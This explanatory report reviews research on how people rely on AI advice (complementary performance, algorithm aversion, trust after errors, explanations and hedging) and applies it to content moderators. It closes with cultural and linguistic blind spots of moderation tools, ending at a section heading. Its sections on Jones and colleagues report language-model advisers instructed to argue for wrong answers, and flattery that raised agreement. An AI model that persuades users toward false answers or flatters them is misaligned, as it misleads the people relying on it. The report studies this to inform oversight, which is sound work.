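In the 2026 figures, adding AI no longer brought a large improvement over people alone where people were better than the AI to begin with. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because those studies may have differed in other ways too.

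### What it takes to beat the better of the two

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 posts in 100 and a moderator on 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2 posts. That leaves 8 posts that only she gets right and 18 that only the classifier gets right. If she always picked the right answer when they disagreed, the team would get 98 posts right.

The picture changes if the same posts tend to fool both of them. The share of posts on which both are wrong is

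P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. The moderator is now the only one who is right on just 2 posts in 100, and even perfect choices would take the team no higher than 92.

She also has to make those choices. If she keeps every answer on which she and the classifier agree, she beats the classifier only when she corrects more of its mistakes than she rejects of its right answers. In terms of relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR), the condition is

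RSR × (posts only she gets right) > (1 − RAIR) × (posts only the AI gets right)

Say her RSR is 0.75. With unrelated mistakes she corrects 6 of the classifier's errors, so she can afford to reject at most 5 of the 18 answers that only it gets right. With ρ = 0.5 she corrects 1.5 errors on average and has to accept more than 10.5 of the 12 answers that only the classifier gets right, which takes a RAIR above 0.875. If nothing on the screen or in the post helps her tell good advice from bad, she can't meet the condition at all, because she will reject the same share of both and there is more good advice to reject. (When the person is the more accurate of the two, the corrections she accepts have to outnumber the right answers of her own that she gives up.)

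A team can outperform both of its members only if they err on different cases and something shows which of them is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, analyse teams that use confidence for this. In their model, when two partners share most of their mistakes, they disagree mostly on cases where neither is sure, so comparing their confidence reveals little. In their example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time. If both trained at the same institution and their errors correlate at 0.8, combining their answers probably won't help, whereas at 0.4 it can. They also give a formula for the highest error correlation at which a team can still outperform its members, but its simple form holds for equally accurate partners who do little better than guess, so a platform shouldn't apply it to a good classifier. The analysis also leaves out discussion,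 in which two people may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Experiments suggest that teams have less to gain when people and the AI tend to get the same cases right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues found that AI assistance helped less on one task, where the AI's errors overlapped more with people's than on the others. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), Ma and colleagues found that teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but only by about 3–4%, because there were few cases that only one of the two could get right.

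A user who doesn't know how good the tool is faces a stricter condition. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a forecaster who wants to be sure that using the AI will beat ignoring it, whatever the AI's quality turns out to be within some range. A rule with that guarantee exists only if

γ < δ × (variance of the forecaster's errors ÷ variance of her estimates)

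Here δ is the lowest covariance the forecaster thinks possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and γ is the highest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's. If errors make up a fifth of the variance in her estimates, γ has to be less than a fifth of δ. A worse forecaster can tolerate more shared error because she has more to gain. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds whenever δ is above zero.

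Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions and found them positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. They also aimed only for people with AI advice to beat people alone, which is easier than beating both people alone and the AI alone.

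More accurate AI tools make complementary performance harder to reach. If a classifier labels 98 of 100 posts correctly, a moderator can correct at most 2 errors, and if those 2 posts are in a dialect, only a moderator who knows it is likely to correct them.

### Doctors who decided first

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) combined experiments from six diagnostic settings, involving just over 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists read knee scans, 7 orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, 21 professionals read heart traces, and 274 took part in three experiments on endoscopy, which examines the gut with a camera. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final one. The AI's accuracy was 78% or 80% in five of the six settings.

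The advice raised accuracy by 2 percentage points according to the paper's summary and by 3.5 according to its pooled results. The gain was about 1 point for the knee scans and 9 for the X-rays. In the X-ray experiment and one of the endoscopy experiments, the doctors were on average more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice, and they improved after seeing it. They therefore achieved complementary performance, since doctors with advice were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone.

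When the AI contradicted them, the doctors kept their diagnosis 72% of the time. Those who had been wrong when the AI was right stayed wrong about twice as often as they changed their minds, and those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept the right diagnosis about five times as often as they gave it up. These ratios correspond very roughly to a RAIR of one third and an RSR of just over 0.8. Under-reliance was the more common fault in every setting except the X-rays, where the doctors took most of the good advice.

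Cabitza and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was only 28% overall, and between 17% and 39% in the separate settings. This doesn't mean that doctors mishandled the advice in the other 72% of cases, because the percentage is based on all cases, including those in which doctor and AI agreed from the start. When both are right, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor's confidence then rises. A radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis can't become more confident, so her case lowers the percentage.

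### Why other studies find too much reliance

In much of the literature, people with AI advice make worse decisions than the person or the AI would make alone. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, cites experiments on diabetes meal planning and loan decisions in which people followed poor recommendations and did worse than the AI alone.

One likely reason is that Cabitza's doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, so changing it meant going back on a recorded decision. This reluctance doesn't seem to require medical training. The laypeople who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues also answered first, and they changed their answers in about 30% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, much like the doctors.

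But order can't be the whole explanation. In the disease-screening study by von Felten and colleagues, laypeople also answered first, and with one version of the tool they accepted 55% of the good advice and 42% of the bad. They had to distinguish between a cold, influenza and dengue fever using a list of vague symptoms, so they had little reason to be sure of their first answers. A specialist looking at a familiar kind of scan has much more reason to be sure. Samu and colleagues describe the same divide between individuals, with self-confident people tending to reject correct advice and less confident people tending to accept wrong advice.

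The effect of high stakes is harder to judge. A doctor who is liable for a missed fracture might check the AI more carefully, or might follow it because disagreeing is harder to defend. The medical experiments don't show which happens, because they were simulations in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer.

### The pull of the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first judgement one meets and adjust it too little. It leads a doctor who makes her own diagnosis first to under-rely on the AI, which Cabitza and colleagues call self-anchoring bias. If she sees the AI's answer first, anchoring leads her to over-rely on it.

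Most moderators see the AI's label as soon as they open a post, so the medical results are no reason to expect them to under-rely on it. If the doctors under-relied on AI advice because of anchoring, moderators who see the label first should over-rely on it.

Some of this stubbornness may be sensible. A doctor knows her own reasons for a diagnosis but may see only the AI's conclusion, and an AI that is right 80% of the time is not obviously more reliable than she is. But it also led the doctors to reject most of the corrections they needed.

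### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice, whereas earlier researchers mainly described it as a failure of attention or understanding. In this account, people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. Five studies tested this with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions but not others, which may help explain why other experiments had found no benefit.

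If this account holds for moderation, people will check least where the tool is usually right. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to read the thread around a post, and doing so always reveals whether the label is wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a moderator spends ten minutes, on average, for each error she finds. If 40% are wrong, she spends 75 seconds. She therefore has good reason to check posts from the group with more errors more often, provided she can tell which group a post belongs to.

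The moderator and the platform's users may also disagree about whether checking the tool's advice is worth the time. If her target is a number of posts per hour, checking makes it harder for her to meet, while the person whose harmless post she removes is harmed when she doesn't check. Pressing "remove" without reading the thread can then be a reasonable choice for her every time, and a training course on the tool's weaknesses won't change her incentives.

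### When the thing to detect is rare

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. For example, a moderator whose classifier catches 90% of violations might assume that a flagged post has a 90% chance of breaking the rules. In the earlier example of false alarms, the true chance was about 8%. Von Felten and colleagues note that doctors make the same mistake with screening tests.

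Their own experiment tested what happens when a tool's training data misrepresent how common each disease is. They told 46 adults in the United Kingdom that in Europe colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare. Each participant then diagnosed 60 invented patients with the help of each of two tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on cases that were about 90% dengue. The researchers chose the test cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

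| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Participants who mostly kept to their own judgement | 7 of 46 | 39 of 46 |

People using the dengue-heavy tool rejected nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. Von Felten and colleagues think participants noticed the tool's slant and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

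Some of the measured under-reliance may instead have been proper use of the base rate participants were given. The cases for the dengue-heavy tool included an unusually large number of dengue patients, so much of its correct advice was "dengue". Participants had just learned that dengue is very rare, so they had good grounds to reject that advice.

As participants worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy tool, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. They seem to have picked up the tool's bias toward dengue while rejecting most of its recommendations. Von Felten and colleagues added this analysis after registering their study plan, and the sample was small, so the finding needs to be replicated.

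### From short online tasks to a moderator's shift

These experiments rely mostly on novices and tend to use tasks that differ from real work. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed the tasks used in recent experiments and concluded that researchers largely overlook realistic decision-making.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people with AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.12), and in conditions without feedback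 they tended to do slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is reliably different from zero, and none of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. Still, the poor average result in the meta-analysis may partly reflect participants having no way to find out when the AI was wrong.

Working moderators have far more practice, but they don't necessarily get useful feedback. They may learn that a decision was wrong only when a user appeals or a senior reviewer samples it, which happens days later and for a small share of posts. Participant type made no reliable difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants. Figures from crowd experiments may therefore understate how much the same advice would help professionals.

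Laboratory tools are also wrong unusually often. Researchers need plenty of bad advice to measure how people handle it, so von Felten and colleagues' tools were wrong half the time. A moderator whose tool errs on one post in twenty catches fewer mistakes by checking, so over-reliance may be more common at work than in these experiments. The medical study avoids some of these problems because its participants were professionals, but they answered questionnaires about at most 120 cases, in an order that few moderation screens use.

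The arithmetic of complementary performance is the same for professionals and novices, but each team has to measure its own error rates and how much its members' errors overlap. To find out whether its moderators improve on the tool, a platform has to score the moderators alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same sample of posts, separately for each language. Few researchers have done this even in the laboratory. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 synthesis tested the AI alone.

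## What makes people start relying on an AI tool, and what makes them stop?

People tend to rely on an AI tool from the first time they use it, and to cut back only once they learn that it has made mistakes. In experiments where participants weren't told the right answers, they were about as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

### First encounters

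Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people the same advice under two labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

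Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163, and then changes their guess to 153 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

| Task | Advice labelled "algorithm" | Same advice labelled as coming from people |
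|---|---|---|
| Guessing a weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether two people would get on | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Of 52 other participants, 39 chose advice from an algorithm over advice from another person. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking task, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

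Although participants preferred the algorithm, they under-relied on the advice under either label, moving less than halfway toward a nearly perfect estimate of the man's weight. The preference also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. An experienced moderator may therefore start out more sceptical of a classifier than a new recruit, sometimes without good reason.

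The kind of task may matter too. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite studies in which people avoided algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. Moderating jokes and insults could seem subjective. But Logg and colleagues found the opposite for predicting romantic attraction, which is also subjective. One of the medical findings also looks weaker after Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined its data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. They found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI had the better record, they preferred the AI.

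### After a visible mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well each applicant would do there. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's performance from the same information.

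Before the paid part, most participants went through 15 applicants and learned the true result after each one. Some saw how the model's predictions compared with the results, some saw how their own compared, and some saw both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction that came close enough.

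The model did better than people in all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, but participants who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who shrugs off picking a slow route to work but may stop using a navigation system that picks the same route.

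Logg and colleagues point out that *Algorithm appreciation* is consistent with the 2015 paper, since both describe people who begin by favouring the algorithm. In the 2015 paper's control groups, where people had not yet seen the model perform, more of them chose the model than chose the human. The 2015 paper adds that people turn away from the algorithm when they see it err, even if it still errs less than they do. The two papers seem to conflict because researchers have often cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

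In both papers, the advice was a number from a statistical formula, with no explanation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give reasons and answer objections, which might help users learn more about how good the advice is, or make them easier to mislead.

### Assistants that were always, sometimes or never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to a language model's track record over several conversations. Participants each answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right overall. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered those five again.

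The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time.

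The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it. Half the students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

The fourth study recruited adults online and gave all of them feedback. Advice came from either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers analysed the last answers of 263 people who received advice. Each person's last question was one they felt sure about, whether or not they were right.

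| Last conversation | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Sure, with feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | not tested |
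| Sure, with feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference to how many participants ended with the adviser's answer. The share was 48% for the never-right adviser and 38% for the always-right adviser, but with groups of this size the gap could easily be chance.

With feedback, people followed the adviser that was never right much less. But 61% of unsure participants switched to its answer even after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. Some of this switching was guesswork, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of these participants would have switched by chance. Participants who were sure of a correct answer switched 21% of the time, which was not reliably more than chance.

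### A good record can mislead too

In the experiment behind the 67% and 21%, the participant's first answer to the last question was always right and the adviser was always wrong, so every switch was over-reliance. The two figures therefore don't prove that feedback produces calibrated reliance. Participants with feedback had a relative self-reliance (RSR) score of 0.79 with the adviser that had never been right, but only 0.33 with the one that had been right until then.

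These participants had been 95% sure of their answers on average. After seeing the adviser proved right four times, two thirds of them let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who'd had equally helpful conversations but no confirmation that the adviser was right. From the feedback, participants learned how good the adviser had been, which is useful for deciding how often to follow it, but this didn't help them recognise the case where it was wrong.

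The same could happen to a moderator whose classifier has an excellent record on English posts. Weekly reports confirming this give her good reason to follow it more, but she may then accept its label on the one post in a hundred that it got wrong and she had read correctly.

### Does trust have to be earned?

Participants relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with participants in their first conversation, they ended with its answer 83% of the time.

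Errors then reduced reliance, provided people learned about them. In the first experiment, with feedback, the share of disagreements in which people adopted the adviser's answer fell over four conversations from 56% to 35% for the never-right adviser and from 77% to 54% for the half-right one. There was no such decline without feedback.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Most of their results fit this, but a good record may also raise trust somewhat. In the first experiment, reliance on the always-right adviser rose from 80% to 95% over the same four conversations. In the fourth, the planned comparison showed no reliable increase, but a later one that adjusted for how often the adviser argued for true answers showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

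### Noticing an error without drawing the lesson

The students who got no feedback had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the third experiment's early conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its correct claims and 48% of its false ones. But on the last question, those whose adviser had never been right followed it as readily as others followed an adviser that had always been right.

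Participants distinguished good advisers from bad ones more in their ratings than in their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the never-right adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its last piece of advice. In the second, participants rated the always-right adviser as being wrong less often than the never-right one, but relied on both equally. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance for older machines.

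Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a moderator might rightly overrule the tool's label on a post in her own dialect but treat the error as a one-off. Her view of the tool would stay the same, and she would follow its next label on a post she finds obscure.

People also need some knowledge to resist a false argument. Across the four experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when participants were 90% sure of their first answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive when they were 50% sure. Confidence is still a poor safeguard, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

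People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, perhaps because they were more willing to work through the adviser's arguments. Self-rated expertise in the subject did not make people harder to persuade.

### AI advisers and human advisers

Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, participants' final answers matched their adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 realised it was an AI.

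The AI's record mattered more than the human's. Reliance on the AI was 90% when it had always been right and 55% when it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people judged a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. But reliance on the AI started higher, so it had more room to drop. People followed an AI that had been wrong half the time about as often as a human who had always been right.

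This doesn't show that a moderator would follow a classifier over an experienced colleague. The human advisers were fellow participants who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, and 48% of the time it differed from the one they had chosen. They also knew little about the questions. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

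### Few trials, easy feedback and nothing to lose

Participants had five conversations in one sitting, whereas a moderator may see hundreds of labels in a day. All the participants who received no feedback were students at one American university. The advisers were also instructed to persuade, and language models in ordinary use are rarely instructed to argue for a wrong answer.

A classifier that shows only a label gives no reasons, so it is more like the one-line hints in the third experiment, such as "The correct answer is: A", than the conversations. On the last question, people followed the hints 17% of the time, against 42% for conversations. But the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed hints from an assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed hints from one that had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Moderators may therefore be harder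 to mislead with a bare label than with a chatbot's reasons, but they may have just as much trouble judging the classifier's record without feedback.

Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for correct answers, so they can't rule out that people would be more careful with something at stake. Another experiment gives little reason to expect this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice gave correct answers about 18 percentage points less often than participants without it. They also said "I don't know" about 16 points less often, and their confidence was 46 points higher. When the stakes were raised, the increase in confidence was about 36 points instead, but the loss of accuracy didn't reliably change.

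The drop in "I don't know" answers is a concern for moderation, where the equivalent of that answer is passing a post to someone who knows the community better. A moderator who has just read a confident label may not realise she needs to ask for help.

### What people infer from an explanation

If people can't check an answer, they have to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence three language models assigned to their answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the models' explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions.

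Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in those answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a tool labels 200 posts. It is 90% confident on 100 of them and right on 90, and 60% confident on the other 100 and right on 60. Its explanations all sound equally assured, so the moderator gives every label an 85% chance of being right. A common measure of miscalibration sorts cases into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

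calibration error = Σ (share of cases in group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

The tool's error is 0. The moderator has only one group, in which her confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 75%, so her error is 0.10.

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the tool in the example scores 0.70 and the moderator 0.50. A warning that the tool is right only 75% of the time would fix her calibration error but leave her AUC at 0.50, because she still couldn't tell which labels to doubt.

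In the experiments, the models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on this measure, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

### Length and hedging

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations, using long ones (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), short ones, and single sentences such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People had more confidence in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences.

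Moderators may therefore agree more often with a tool that writes a paragraph about every post than with one that writes a line, even if the first is no more accurate. Fluent writing may also hide the signs of a bad answer. Jones and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged advisers quite well without feedback, because the advice was numerical and some of the numbers were plainly absurd. They suggest that a language model can make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

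Hedging had a more useful effect. People had less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those with "I am somewhat sure", and most in those with "I am sure". By default, the wording didn't depend on how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues therefore picked out the cases in which it happened to match, such as an unsure phrase on a low-confidence answer. In these cases both gaps narrowed. (They simulated this from existing responses and didn't test a tool that chooses its own wording.)

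In the exam experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves. Matched wording helped them judge when to doubt the model, but it did not make their answers more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases.

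A hedge is useful to a moderator only if she can act on it. The message "I am not sure this is a threat" may prompt a moderator who speaks the dialect to reread the thread, but one who doesn't speak it is left unsure and still has a target to meet. Rathi and colleagues also found that a hedge can carry different weight in different languages.

### Flattery

Language models often flatter their users or agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics in more than 3,500 conversations and checked which ones were associated with persuasion. When the model's opening message contained flattery, the odds that the participant eventually agreed were about 2.5 times as high. For example, if 70% of people agreed without flattery, about 85% would agree with it.

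Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. A participant who seems friendly or undecided might both attract compliments and be easier to persuade. To allow for some of this, they took into account how the participant had opened the conversation, for instance by disagreeing or asking a question.

Removing flattery is unlikely to solve the problem. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet people still adopted GPT-5's answers most of the time. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. So were phrases that acknowledged the other person's view, but the models used those phrases mostly when arguing against them.

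### Winning trust back after an error

Suppose a moderator judges a tool purely by its record and considers it 90% accurate. After one error, the tool has to give nine correct labels to bring its record back to 90%. In general, the number of correct answers needed to make up for an error is

a ÷ (1 − a)

where a is the accuracy to restore. At 95% it takes 19 correct labels. She also has to learn that they were correct. If she finds out the truth about one label in a hundred, nine confirmed labels will take about 900 posts. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right that a machine's mistake counts for more than a person's, it will take longer still.

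The order of a tool's errors can affect whether a person relies on it, because she acts on the record so far. A tool that gets 2 of 20 labels wrong is 90% accurate whether the errors come first or last. If the first two labels are wrong, she may stop reading the labels and never notice that the next 18 are right. If the errors come last, she will already have relied on the tool for 18 posts and will have a good record to weigh against the errors.

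Early impressions also depend a great deal on luck. A tool that is right 95% of the time has a 23% chance of making at least one error in its first five labels, while a tool that is right only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of making none. A moderator who judges tools on so few labels could easily reject the better one and accept the worse one.

The experiments on error show more about how people lose trust than about how they regain it. In the business-school study, participants made one choice that applied to all ten paid predictions and got no feedback while making them, so they had no chance to regain trust in the model. Jones and colleagues stopped after the fifth conversation. Trust doesn't always collapse after an error, though. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer system's arguments after seeing it err.

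Limited evidence suggests that a bad record can make people less receptive to good advice. In a study by Jones and colleagues, true claims changed people's confidence less, relative to false claims, when their adviser had never been right than when it had always been right. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a history of errors would make participants weigh each argument more carefully. But this comparison included only 76 people, and the adviser's record made no reliable difference to which answer they chose.

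Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tested an apology. An apology alone would give a moderator no reason to expect the next label to be right. An explanation can help if it shows her which kinds of posts the classifier mislabels, because she can then ignore its labels on those posts and keep using it for the rest.

Users can't be counted on to work out why an AI tool gives wrong answers. After four wrong answers, participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because a tool may be safe for other tasks if its errors come from a gap in its training, but not if someone set it up to deceive.

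Letting people adjust a tool's output is another way to keep them using it after it makes mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A moderator who can only keep or remove a post can't make a slight change to the tool's recommendation, but she could if she were also able to add a warning or limit the post's reach. This kind of control may stop people from abandoning a tool that performs better than they do, but it doesn't show them which of its answers to change.

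### When nobody reveals the right answer

Jones and colleagues' participants learned about four errors within minutes, but a moderator may take months to learn about that many. If she handles 1,000 posts a week, and 50 of them are in a dialect where the tool is wrong 40% of the time, she gets 20 wrong labels on those posts every week. Senior reviewers who check one post in a hundred will find only one of these errors every five weeks, on average, and it will probably look like an isolated slip.

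A user can appeal when a moderator removes a harmless post, but the author of a threat has no reason to complain that it is still up. The moderator will therefore tend to hear about the AI tool's wrong "remove" labels more than its wrong "keep" labels. She may come to distrust the "remove" labels but not the "keep" labels, regardless of which error is more common.

Without feedback, a user may judge an AI tool by how often it agrees with her. Jones and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people did roughly this, putting more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. This worked as long as their own answers were mostly right. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by having the adviser agree with participants in exactly half of the early conversations and ensuring that participants had been wrong on half of those questions.

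Agreement is a poor guide when a tool shares its user's blind spots. Suppose the moderator from the earlier example, who is right on 80 posts in 100, could use any of three tools:

| Tool | Posts it judges correctly (of 100) | Posts on which it agrees with her | Posts on which it could correct her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with unrelated mistakes | 90 | 74 | 18 |
| Accurate, with overlapping mistakes (correlation 0.5) | 90 | 86 | 12 |
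| As accurate as she is, with exactly her mistakes | 80 | 100 | 0 |

If she goes by agreement, she will trust the third tool most, although it can never correct her.

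## Where do moderation tools miss cultural and linguistic context?

Moderation tools miss context most often when the meaning of a post depends on something outside it, such as who wrote it or recent local events. They also make more mistakes in languages where their developers had little text. Recent models have narrowed the gap between languages, but they still have trouble with quotation, slang and rules specific to one community.

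### What the tool receives

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial moderation services usually work. A platform sends the service a post's text, with details such as its language and location, and gets back a score for each type of harm. The platform sets a threshold and decides what to do with posts that score above it.

Newer tools can take in more context. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, a written policy and the post. A sample prompt adds the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. For video, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha note in *Think Outside the Data* (2025) that companies rely heavily on captions, transcripts and subtitles, which leave out the speaker's tone of voice.

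A member of the community knows things that these fields don't contain. She may know that two people trading insults are cousins, or that the nickname in a post refers to a local councillor.

### Kinds of context failure

In the table, the examples from Kenya come from Shahid and colleagues' interviews, and the others are invented.

| Kind of failure | Post | What a member of the community knows |
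|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "What's up, dawg" | Friendly in the United States, disrespectful in Kenya |
| Mixed languages | "#TupataneTuesday" | Swahili and English for "let's meet on Tuesday" |
| Reclaimed words | "Queer book club tonight, bring cake" | The members use this word for themselves |
| Quoting | "A man on the bus told me to 'go home'. I was born here." | The writer is reporting an insult |
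| Irony | "Day three without water. What a gifted mayor." | The taps are dry and the writer is angry |
| Local political references | "See you at the fountain" | Protests in this town start at the fountain |
| Coded terms that change | "Sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do") | A popular song title that some people used to spread hatred around Kenya's 2022 election |
| Loss in translation | "Break a leg tonight!" | A wish for good luck, which sounds like a threat when translated word for word |

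These failures can cause both wrongful removals and missed abuse. A tool that misreads the bus passenger's post removes a complaint about racism, while one that treats "sipangwi" only as a song title leaves a taunt online. Coded words also go out of date. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people had used a different word, "madoadoa" (spots), to stir up hatred in the 2007–08 election.

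More input would fix some of these errors but not others. The post about the bus contains everything a reader needs to recognise a quotation. The joke about the mayor makes sense only to someone who knows about the water, and people may not mention that even in a longer thread, because they all already know.

### An audit of five commercial services

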